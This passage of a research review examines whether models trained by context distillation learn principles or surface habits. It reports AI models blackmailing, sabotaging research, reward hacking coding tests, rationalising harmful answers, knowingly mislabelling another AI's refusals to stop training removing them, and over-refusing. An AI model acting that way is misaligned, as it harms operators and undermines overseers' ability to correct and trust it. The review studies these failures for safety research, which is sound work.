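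An important difference is that Lampinen and colleagues kept the original facts in the training data, whereas context distillation deletes the principle. Another of their findings suggests that deletion has an advantage. With the added inferences, fine-tuning worked better when the researchers split documents into single sentences. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence that the preceding text already makes likely. If so, leaving the principle in the transcripts would make the right answers easy to predict, and training would change the student less.

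Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching a procedure, which is more like a principle than a fact is. They invented an operation on algebraic expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. With few examples, the prompted model again did better than the fine-tuned one. When fine-tuning used eight examples, beginning each answer with a note on the kinds of expression in the problem helped, but putting the note after the answer didn't. The benefit may therefore come from writing the note before answering. If so, a student that learns to go straight to the answer would lose that benefit.

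### How far do results from people carry over?

The letters in a laboratory grammar mean nothing to the people who study them, but a language model already has some concept of "irreversible" from pretraining. This should make it more likely to learn the principle, because fine-tuning only has to connect a familiar idea to a new habit. In the earlier calculation with an ideal learner, this familiarity would raise the principle's starting odds. A model may therefore be able to learn more from transcripts than people's weak results on grammars suggest. But pretraining also makes rival concepts such as "delete" and "avoid blame" familiar, and familiarity can't determine which of two familiar rules a model learns, as Gao and colleagues' results with addition and subtraction showed.

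The evidence that familiar material helps is stronger for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model did much worse. Ghosh and colleagues found that prompted models did worst with symbols that had hardly occurred in pretraining, while fine-tuned models were much less affected.

People in grammar experiments also see far fewer examples than models usually do in fine-tuning. How this difference affects learning depends on how varied the examples are. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review, describes a study that gave people and transformers the same task of matching images to labels. Both used the context when the data was varied and relied on memory when it was repetitive. People coped better than the transformers when the kind of data changed.

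Repetition may also affect models more than people. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J is also influenced by how often each word occurs. By analogy, a thousand nearly identical examples of deletion requests would strengthen "ask when the request says delete" more in a model than in a person. Training on many examples thus favours learning the surface pattern if the requests are narrow, and probably favours learning the rule if they include many kinds of irreversible action.

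People can also learn in two ways during a single experiment. In *Human Curriculum Effects Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) start from the finding that people learn tasks with a simple rule better when related examples come together, and tasks without one better when the examples are mixed. Their networks showed the first pattern when learning from the prompt and the second when learning through weight updates. People who work out a rule in the laboratory may therefore resemble a prompted model more than a fine-tuned one. This difference makes a fine-tuned student more likely than such people to learn the surface.

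Finally, the teacher and student may begin as the same network. This has no exact human equivalent, but the closest is a person who forgets a rule, keeps every skill used in applying it, and then studies their own past answers. Starting from the same network should make the student more likely to learn the rule, because it already has whatever the teacher uses to recognise an irreversible action and only has to start using it without being told to. It still has to learn when to do so, and if every example is a deletion, it may learn to check for irreversibility only when asked to delete something.

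## Do models trained on rule-guided answers follow the rule in new situations?

Testing whether a student model has learned when to use its teacher's skills requires situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues ran such tests, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.

Their main tests are honeypots, invented situations that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. In the blackmail test, the agent reads a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the man handling the wipe is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. In the other two tests, an agent can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to a shorter post by Kutasov and colleagues.

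When models blackmailed, they often recognised the ethical problem. In one transcript, the agent calls its plan "an ethical gray area" but goes ahead because its goal seems more important.

Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar setting was the main problem. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools. Good behaviour was therefore associated with chat, a surface feature, and the models behaved worse once they could send emails. To test this explanation, the researchers added varied system prompts and tools the tasks didn't require to chat-based training tasks, without changing the users' requests. Misconduct in the honeypots then fell faster during training. Part of Claude Sonnet 4's good behaviour also depended on the AI's name, since it sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude.

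### Training on near copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, collected a model's answers, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training on these reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then collected new answers with additional instructions in the system prompt, again kept only the well-behaved ones, and deleted the instructions before training. The best version of this method reduced misconduct to about 3%.

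| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, good answers only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, answered under deleted instructions | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites requests | | 2% |
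| Advice, without the step that rewrites answers | | 19% |

The best instructions told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within society's rules and oppose deception. They also told it to argue loudly for changing any rule it thought unjust, but to leave the decision to humans.

The student may have learned these principles. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts, so something other than its choices must have made the difference. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

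Kutasov and colleagues point to the reasoning, meaning the explanation in the answer itself, since the models' separate thinking mode was off. With the added instructions, the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, whereas without them it often ignored the chance to misbehave. The shorter post instead describes the step as rewriting the answers to include deliberation about values, but either way the student had more ethical discussion to copy.

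Two sample transcripts show how much of the instructions this discussion could preserve. Without instructions, an assistant for boat repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity, but most of the passage weighs its goals against the risks. With instructions, another assistant refuses to falsify performance data and writes that it is "explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules", which is very close to the wording of the deleted prompt. At least in this case, deleting the system prompt didn't remove its principles from the student's training data, because the assistant's answer stated them in the first person.

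The student may have learned the principles, or it may have learned to write a paragraph about ethics, which then influences its choice, whenever a situation looks like a dilemma. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with invented algebra makes the second possibility plausible, because a note helped their model only when it came before the answer. To test which it learned, a developer could train one student on the same answers without the ethical discussion, and another on answers with equally long discussions of something else. The habit alone might satisfy a developer, but it would fail wherever the model doesn't recognize a dilemma.

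The student may instead have learned only to recognise this kind of scenario, and the evidence for this is stronger. Training on near copies of the test did not reduce misconduct on Anthropic's held-out automated audit, which tests for a wider range of bad behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

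The fall from 15% to 3% is therefore good evidence that a student learns more from its teacher's answers than which action to take, but weak evidence that it learned a principle it can use in other situations.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The same researchers' second dataset, "difficult advice", is a better test of transfer. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, which Kutasov and colleagues picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Attacks come faster than the staff can handle, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a threshold, but suggests letting the system take easily reversible measures at once and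 requiring a person's approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. This advice is much like the principle about actions that cannot be undone.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct in the honeypots as much as training on 85 million tokens of near copies. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of the automated audit. It had to apply what it learned from users' dilemmas to its own, and to act with tools rather than only talk. A model that had learned only "refuse when the emails mention a rival system" would have gained nothing from the advice, so this result rules out the narrowest alternative rules.

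The agent's reasoning also changed after the advice training. In one blackmail test, it considers five options. It decides against using the affair, because that would mean threatening someone to preserve itself, and against passing the gossip to management. It accepts that the company's leaders have legitimately decided to replace it. The agent could not have copied this argument whole from a training conversation about a power grid.

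But the advice data worked only when the answers were rewritten. A model first drafted each answer with a relevant part of Claude's constitution in its system prompt. A fresh copy of the model then read the request, the draft and that part of the constitution, and rewrote the draft to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%.

The version without rewriting is the basic form of context distillation. It worked well when the training data was nearly a copy of the test, but almost failed when the training data was advice. This is probably because Claude Sonnet 4 already gave sensible advice, so the constitution changed its first drafts very little. That left the student little to learn from, as in the base 9 experiments. In the honeypot scenarios, by contrast, the added instructions visibly changed what the assistant wrote.

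It is less clear whether the rewriting put more of the constitution's principles into the answers or just made them more thoughtful and better written. Kutasov and colleagues did not report a version of the experiment in which the model rewrote the answers for quality without seeing the constitution.

The advice was also closer to the test than it looks. To get the principles for the dataset, the researchers showed a model the constitution, described the behaviour that worried them (a model taking extreme action to advance its interests), and asked which principles were relevant. The dilemmas had the same underlying form as the test, a worthwhile goal with an improper shortcut. In their notes, the researchers praised system prompts that gave the assistant goals a badly aligned model could misread. The data therefore kept much of the test's structure while changing its surface, as a transfer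 test should, but the researchers chose that structure partly to prevent this particular failure.

The honeypots also test only for restraint, so a student that had merely become more timid would pass, just as an assistant that asks before every action passes the customer-email case. A fuller test would need counterparts to the backed-up file case, such as an urgent situation in which the agent has clear authority to take a drastic step and should take it.

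### Is it the principles or the polish?

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) ran a version of the missing control. They adapted the advice method to open models with up to 8 billion weights and made two sets of about 18,000 documents, part advice and part fictional stories. One set took its principles from Claude's constitution, and the other from a handbook on careful work that contained no ethical values. The same model wrote, rewrote and filtered both sets in nearly identical ways, so they should have been about equally polished.

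Training on the constitution set made the models better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, and training on the handbook set made them worse, although neither set contained any harmful requests. In simulated office work, where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, training on the constitution set almost eliminated leaking.

The ethical content mattered, because polish alone can't explain this result. The comparison doesn't show which principles the models learned, and general caution may explain part of the effect. When Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted the handbook's effect from the constitution's, the models resisted harmful requests even better, but their refusal rate on harmless requests also rose by 10 to 18 percentage points.

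A more precise way to identify the principle is to change only the principle. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, did this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. They wrote four constitutions. One bases moral judgments on the consequences of actions, one on duties that hold regardless of consequences, and one on the virtues of a good character. The fourth describes an assistant that leaves its ultimate goals to humans. A larger model revised answers to the same requests under each constitution, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of revisions.

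Some students' training data included only one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. These students still became safer across a standard range of harmful requests, including kinds that the researchers had filtered out. This shows transfer, but it doesn't show that the students learned any particular principle, because an assistant following any of the four constitutions would refuse to help with a burglary.

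The researchers then asked the students whether they would say things such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". Each student tended towards the views in its own constitution. For example, the one trained on consequentialist answers to a single kind of request agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. Since the requests were the same, the difference must have come from the revised answers. However, this measures only what the students endorse, and a student could pick up the vocabulary of consequences or duty from the answers and recognise it in a questionnaire. To show whether the students also act on their views, researchers would need to test them on cases where the constitutions require different actions, such as when a lie would prevent serious harm.

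The student models also differed in how well their training generalized. The constitution that produced the safest model after training on all kinds of harmful request did not always produce the safest model after training on only one kind. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a constitution transfers better if pre-training has already given the model a clear idea of a character who thinks as the constitution describes.

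### Character that survives pressure

Developers also use written principles to shape a model's personality. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters and trained three small open models on each constitution. The characters included a sarcastic one, a loving one, one devoted to the flourishing of humanity and one that hides malice in its advice.

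In the first stage of training, a larger teacher model answered requests with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answered the same requests without it. The researchers then trained the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own, using direct preference optimisation, which makes one of two answers more likely relative to the other. In the second stage, the student wrote about itself and held conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on 12,000 of these texts. In one, a relaxed character lists the "eight guiding principles" it lives by. Here, too, the training data partly restated the principles, this time in the student's own words.

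To test whether the character was more than an act, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A separate classifier then predicted the character from each answer. Models given a character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models usually stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that were correct for each character with the share of that character's answers it found. A perfect score is 1.

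| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

These results are strong evidence that a trained character persists. They are weaker evidence that the model learned principles, because a sarcastic or poetic character can be recognised by tone alone. Maiya and colleagues say that their training changes manner more than content. For example, when someone asks where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of a model all decline, each in its own style. The teacher was also a different model from the student, so the student may have learned some of the teacher's general habits along with the constitution.

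They do make the stronger claim that the models learned the spirit of a constitution and not just its letter. They let models choose between pairs of traits from a list of about 150, inferred each choice from the answer, and ranked the traits by Elo score, a chess rating method. Training raised the scores of traits that a constitution described and lowered those of opposite traits that it never mentioned. The three models' rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87 for the loving character.

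Elo scores are relative, however, so some traits have to fall when others rise. The traits that fell were the opposites of those that rose, which is informative, but a model that learned what "loving" means in pre-training will also have learned that it is unlike "arrogant". The model seems to have connected its training to a familiar concept more than worked out what a new rule implies.

The malicious character's constitution favoured plausible but misleading information, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a very different format from the training answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 53.9%, while Qwen's hardly changed, from 74.1% to 73.5%. The habit of misleading people may have carried over to the test in Llama but not in Qwen, though general damage from training on wrong answers could also explain Llama's fall.

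### Rewarding behaviour instead of copying it

In all these methods the student copies answers, at least at first. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used this method at OpenAI in June 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and had a model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, from law to engineering. In one, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require new software. In a good answer, the model looks for a workaround first, or else updates a few idle robots and keeps a way to reverse the change. The grader scored answers using written criteria for each conversation,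 so it guided the student without giving it an answer to copy.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mix. On 44 of 53 outside tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice, the student beat a model trained with the same amount of computing. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Another student, whose 5% contained only health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a test of whether a model avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks.

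The most useful part of the study is a control that the copying experiments lack. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but had the grader reward general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven of them. The gains are therefore explained by what the grader rewarded rather than by practice on difficult conversations.

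The trained model's higher refusal rate explains only a little of its improvement. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real users' conversations, so the gains don't depend entirely on the model detecting that it is being tested.

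Jagadeesh and colleagues also prompted the models to give bad medical advice. The baseline's average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 and the trained model's by 0.12, while a prompt for careful advice helped both about equally. The trained model also degraded less under later fine-tuning on harmful medical answers, but the model it was compared with there had had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

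It is hard to say what this student learned. The researchers suggest that tests of deception, cheating and truthfulness may all partly measure one tendency towards honesty, which would make the tests closer to the training than they look. This explanation is reasonable and describes real transfer. But a model that learns from health conversations to cheat less at coding has probably acquired something broader than any one of the 15 traits, perhaps "do careful, honest work". Although that is welcome here, it would be a problem in the running example if the assistant learned "be careful" when its developer wanted it to ask about irreversible actions and do everything else without asking.

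The two companies used different models, data and tests, and neither compared rewarding with copying under equal conditions, so their results don't show that rewarding works better.

### Where the transfer stops

Combining both methods doesn't always work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then on answers it had written while shown the rules, with the rules deleted, and finally with rewards from a model that judged whether it followed them. The cheese rule is a useful test because the model is unlikely to have had that preference already.

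The trained models adopted the preferences, nearly always choosing the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely chose. In honeypots like Anthropic's, however, two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. Training with the rule against gaming evaluations reduced cheating on short written tasks that stated how a grader would score them, but made little difference on coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

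The researchers then trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In some runs they mixed in conversations where the models were rewarded for following the rules, including the rule against gaming a metric. Adding these conversations did not reduce cheating in code. A rule that the models followed in conversation did not carry over to their work as coding agents, the opposite of what Kutasov and colleagues found with advice and honeypots.

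Several differences could explain this. The model was small, each set of rules had only one training run, and the coding rewards worked against the rule. Khursheed and colleagues describe filtering the answers under the deleted rules but don't mention rewriting them, which was the step that made Anthropic's advice data work.

In another experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in the form of maths problems. Halfway through, the models trained on the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same rewards. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as much, so that rule doesn't seem to explain the difference. By the end, all the models answered harmful requests at about the same rate. The models trained on the rules argued before 92% of their harmful answers that the rules didn't apply,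 for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. The training had evidently taught the models to refer to the rules, but not to follow them reliably.

Even a model that passes the original test may fail a new one. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in which newer models still misbehave. In one, a model has to label whether another AI followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was that it had not followed them. Several Claude models often knowingly gave the wrong label when their prompt said that the correct one would help train such refusals away. They did this much less often when the prompt said that the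 correct label would have the opposite effect.

The result is useful as a divergent case, but it doesn't show that the advice data failed, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and these models had been through many kinds of training. In the blackmail test, a model that acts on its own ethical judgement and a model that is honest and leaves decisions about training to humans would both refuse to blackmail Kyle. They would label the refusal differently, and Claude's constitution asks for the second kind of behaviour.

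## What happens when the rule returns to the prompt or is changed?

Most of the tests so far left the rule out of the student's prompt. Developers can also restore the original rule or add an amended version. Restoring the rule shouldn't change the behaviour of a student that has learned it, because the prompt then contains no new information. An amendment should change only the behaviour it covers.

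Neither test shows much alone, because students that have learned quite different things can pass one of them:

| Student | Rule absent | Original restored | Rule amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the rule | Right | Right | Follows the amendment |
| Has a fixed habit and ignores its prompt | Right | Right | Keeps to the old rule |
| Learned nothing, but obeys its prompt | Wrong | Right | Follows the amendment |
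| Learned to act on the rule only when it is absent | Right | Often wrong | Unpredictable |

### Putting the original back

*When Context Returns*, from June 2026, ran the restoration test on students that had learned by on-policy distillation. Its 14 configurations combined six models with five tasks: medical questions, judging offensive text, mathematics and two grid games. In Sokoban the player pushes a box onto a target, and in FrozenLake the player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole. The context was a system prompt, hints about the game or general advice on solving problems. The main measure was

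harm = P( wrong with the context | right without it )

In eight of the 14 configurations, restoring the context lowered accuracy and made some correct answers wrong. In others, the context still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it. In the rest, it made little difference. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last column is for students trained with a penalty described below.

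| Task and student | Context absent | Context restored | Harm | Harm with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 | 19.7 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
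| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

In the medical results, the small Llama model is the clearest case of training making a model worse at using a prompt. Before training, the prompt raised its score from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, the same prompt lowered its score.

Some of the eight cases are more convincing than others. Accuracy fell by more than nine points in four configurations and by about two points or less in the others where it fell, and each configuration had only one training run. Some of the harm is also due to chance, because the models sampled their answers in the games and mathematics, and a second attempt can fail even with the same prompt. A student with a 64% chance of winning on any board would, on average, lose 36% of the games it had won the first time. The 41.2% harm on FrozenLake is therefore weaker evidence of damage than the 11-point fall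 in games won.

For the medical and offensive-text questions, the models always chose the most likely next word, which removes this source of randomness. But any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer. Qwen3-8B's medical context was the single sentence "You are a helpful assistant", which contains no rule to learn, yet putting it back still made 3.7% of right answers wrong. The Sokoban hints have a different problem because they include a winning sequence of moves for one board, which would mislead a player on most others.

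### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar input?

Harm counts only questions that the student got right without the context, so a lack of knowledge can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that the distillation loss covers only the student's answers to the request without the rule. Training also changes the weights that produce its answers when the rule is included, but nothing in the loss keeps those answers good.

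*When Context Returns* tested a remedy called no-context anchoring, which adds a penalty for inconsistency:

Loss = distillation loss + β × average of KL( p_S(· | x) ‖ p_S(· | c, x) )

Here x is the request, c the context and p_S the student's probabilities. Training holds the first distribution fixed, so the penalty pulls the student's answers with the context towards its answers without it. The weight β was 0.5 in most configurations. The penalty reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. However, about two-thirds of the total reduction came from three of the four game configurations.

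By a standard inequality, restoring the context can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2). To guarantee that restoring the principle changes the assistant's probability of asking about an email by no more than five percentage points, the penalty would have to keep the KL over the whole answer at or below 0.005 nats.

The penalty's success supports the idea that the input was unfamiliar. Its target is the student's own answers, so it adds no information about the rule. With the penalty, the small Llama model's score with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, while its score without the prompt barely changed (74.7%).

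However, a student can also avoid the penalty by ignoring the context, like the student with a fixed habit in the first table. The smaller FrozenLake student may have done something like this. After ordinary distillation, the hints raised its win rate from 73.4% to 86.5%. After training with the penalty, it won 74.5% without the hints and 70.1% with them. The natural next step would be to give such students an amended rule, which the paper did not do.

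In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to follow decision trees about pictures of coloured shapes. The first question in a tree might be whether there is any cyan object, and after up to six such questions the tree ended in a response such as "Case 24". Some trees were all text, and others used small pictures in the conditions. Another policy set out which version of a tool to use for which customer. The table gives the results, in percent, for one version of their full training method.

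| Policy | Policy absent | Original restored | Policy changed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in words | 65.9 | 35.2 | 48.7 |
| Trees with pictures | 84.7 | 69.9 | 82.7 |
| Choice of tools | 81.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 |

Restoring the original policy to the prompt hurt performance in all three cases. On both kinds of tree, the student did better with an entirely new tree under the old name than with the tree it had trained on. Missing knowledge can't easily explain this, because the student could apply much of the old tree from memory and could read a new one from its prompt. Having the old tree both in memory and in the prompt seems to have made it perform worse. The prompt for the changed policy also announced an update, which may account for part of the gap.

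Restoring a prompt doesn't always hurt. In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) distilled worked examples, instructions and personas into a model and often got better results when they put the same prompt back. On a test of school mathematics, the model with its examples restored scored 1.4 points above the 79.6% published by its developer, Meta. Restoring instructions often strengthened their effect too. That is also a failure of invariance, since an assistant that already holds a principle shouldn't ask about more actions each time it rereads that principle. Bhargava and colleagues trained on answers the teacher had written and adjusted only a small set of added weights, sometimes for as little as five minutes. Such light training may not have changed how the model reads prompts, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

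### When the rule changes

A model that fails under a changed rule may have lost the skill the task needs, or it may still be following the old rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a way to tell these apart. In their card game, a player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in every training prompt and as 5 or 7 in the test prompts. During training, success under the new values usually rose briefly and then fell to near zero.

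The researchers then built "fake" tests, in which the prompt gave the new values but the grader used the old ones. A fine-tuned Llama model scored about as well on these as on the original game, so it had kept the skill but was still applying the old values. When the researchers varied the card values during training and stated them each time, success on unseen values improved greatly and scores on the fake tests fell.

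In that experiment the rule stayed in the training prompts, but it never changed, so the model could learn to ignore it. Context distillation removes the rule, which gives the student even less practice at reading it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes the same failure in models trained to classify harmful requests. When asked "is the user French?", a trained model still answered yes if the request involved the kinds of harm it had seen in training, although it had answered correctly before training. Adding ordinary instruction-following data to the training reduced the problem.

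### Business policies with nested conditions

Real policies contain many rules. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a generator of artificial policies to study what makes a policy hard to learn. A typical policy has five tasks, each of which needs five values. The agent looks up records in databases, works out the values by the policy's rules and submits them with a tool. It succeeds only if every action is correct. The generator controls how deeply the conditions nest, from a single if-else choice per value at depth 1 to three levels of nested choices at depth 3.

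Liu and colleagues replaced the policy with an identifying number and fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models on up to 30,000 correct transcripts. The transcripts contained reasoning that the researchers had prepared, so the models had better examples than the prompted teacher's answers used in ordinary context distillation. The table shows the percentage of tasks the models completed after training on all 30,000.

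| Depth | Qwen2.5, transcripts | Qwen2.5, extra training | Qwen3, policy in prompt | Qwen3, transcripts | Qwen3, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 99 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| 3 | 52 | 85 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

With transcripts alone, Qwen2.5's success fell by 46 percentage points between depth 1 and depth 3. The scoring exaggerates the change in the model's grasp of individual rules. If a request involves one task with five values and errors are independent, 52% success means the model gets about 88% of the values right, since 0.88^5 ≈ 0.52.

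Part of the difficulty also lies in following nested rules, whether the model reads them in its prompt or learned them in training. Untrained Qwen3 with the policy in its prompt fell by 29 points over the same range, while the trained version without the policy fell by 42. The 13-point difference is a rough estimate of how much harder deeper nesting makes it to learn the rules from transcripts.

For the extra training, a model first sorted the policy's clauses into four types. The researchers' examples come from an airline:

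- **Facts:** a refund takes five to seven business days.
- **Habits:** list the details and get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking.
- **Simple conditions:** cancel a trip only if no part of it has been flown.
- **Nested conditions:** the free baggage allowance depends on both membership level and cabin class.

The model then wrote training material, with paraphrases and question-answer pairs for every clause, demonstrations for habits, and thousands of simulated cases for conditions. This material helped most when there was little data or the nesting was deep. With only 1,000 transcripts at depth 3, it raised Qwen2.5's success from 0% to 36%.

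The simulated cases, which were meant to help with nested conditions in particular, account for only part of the gain from the extra material. With 30,000 transcripts at depth 3, Qwen3 scored 36% without any extra material, 44% with all of it except the simulated cases, and 47% with all of it. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Citing, replacing and overriding a policy

Liu and colleagues also asked the trained models questions about the policy, gave them an entirely new policy, or told them that parts of the old one had changed. These are Qwen3's scores at depth 3, out of 100:

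| Test | Untrained, policy in prompt | 30,000 transcripts | Extra training, 1,000 transcripts | Extra training, 30,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 53 | 36 | 16 | 47 |
| Questions about the policy | 76 | 0 | 59 | 13 |
| Parts of the policy changed | 53 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Entirely new policy | 53 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

With the extra training, more transcripts made the model better at applying the policy and worse at answering questions about it. The decline may have occurred because the transcripts taught the model to respond with tool calls. Its score of exactly zero on the questions suggests answers of the wrong kind more than ignorance of every clause. The pattern also resembles what happens when people practise a stated rule until they no longer need to recall it.

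The failure with a new policy is more serious, because the prompt contained everything the model needed and the untrained model succeeded 53% of the time. Scores on a standard test of instruction following hardly changed, so a general loss of that ability was not the problem. The model may have kept applying the old policy, as in the card game, or it may have been unable to use any policy in its prompt. Liu and colleagues did not grade the answers by the old policy, though doing so would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

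Wang and colleagues had much more success with changed policies. On trees written in words, their full method followed the new tree 48.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the untrained model and 16.4% for a model fine-tuned only on worked reasoning. Their training used ten different trees and included a first stage on the text of the policies. A later stage rewarded correct answers, and the model wrote some of its attempts in that stage with the policy in the prompt. The result fits the card game finding that models need varied rules in training to follow new ones, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

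### Which kinds of rule do worked outputs teach?

No experiment scored the four types of clause separately, so the evidence has to come from different models and tasks.

A student model can learn facts from outputs that state them, but it can't learn, for example, how long refunds take from transcripts that never mention it. Bhargava and colleagues distilled two news items about the arrest and release of Telegram's founder into a model. Its score on 20 questions rose from 5% to 77.5%, close to the 80% it got with the news in its prompt. In another test, a model that had learned about a typhoon in Japan used the information to advise a user to carry an umbrella.

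Habits are probably the easiest to learn, because nearly every output demonstrates them. Models that Bhargava and colleagues trained on instructions came within 8% of the prompted model's performance on held-out questions. *MatheMagic* (2025) found a similar advantage for rules that apply everywhere. A model fine-tuned on altered arithmetic applied one simple, global rule to new problems but largely failed to apply more complicated ones.

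Learning simple conditions takes much more training. At depth 1, Qwen2.5 completed 4% of tasks after 1,000 transcripts, 80% after 5,000 and 98% after 30,000. Values in a database determine whether these conditions hold, but whether an action can be undone is a matter of judgement. High scores on the database rules are therefore weak evidence of whether an assistant would ask before emailing every customer.

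Nested conditions are the hardest to learn from outputs alone, because each transcript shows only the branch that applied. Wang and colleagues' trees had 16 possible responses at depth 4 and 55 at depth 6. For trees written in words, accuracy after fine-tuning on worked reasoning fell from 49.1% at depth 4 to 17.8% at depth 6, and a common error was citing numbered conditions that weren't in the tree. Rewarding correct answers and training on the policy's text raised accuracy at depth 6 to as much as 77.8%. A developer with only worked outputs would probably do better to leave such a rule in the prompt, after checking that training hasn't damaged the model's ability to use it there.

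## What else do the outputs carry besides the rule?

A rule and its surface correlates both concern which requests get which response, such as whether the teacher asks or acts. But the instructions in the teacher's prompt can also affect what its answers mention, what they consider and reject, and how they are worded. A student might therefore pick up a tendency from answers that neither state the instructions nor show the behaviour they call for.

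### Gaming the tests after training on honest answers

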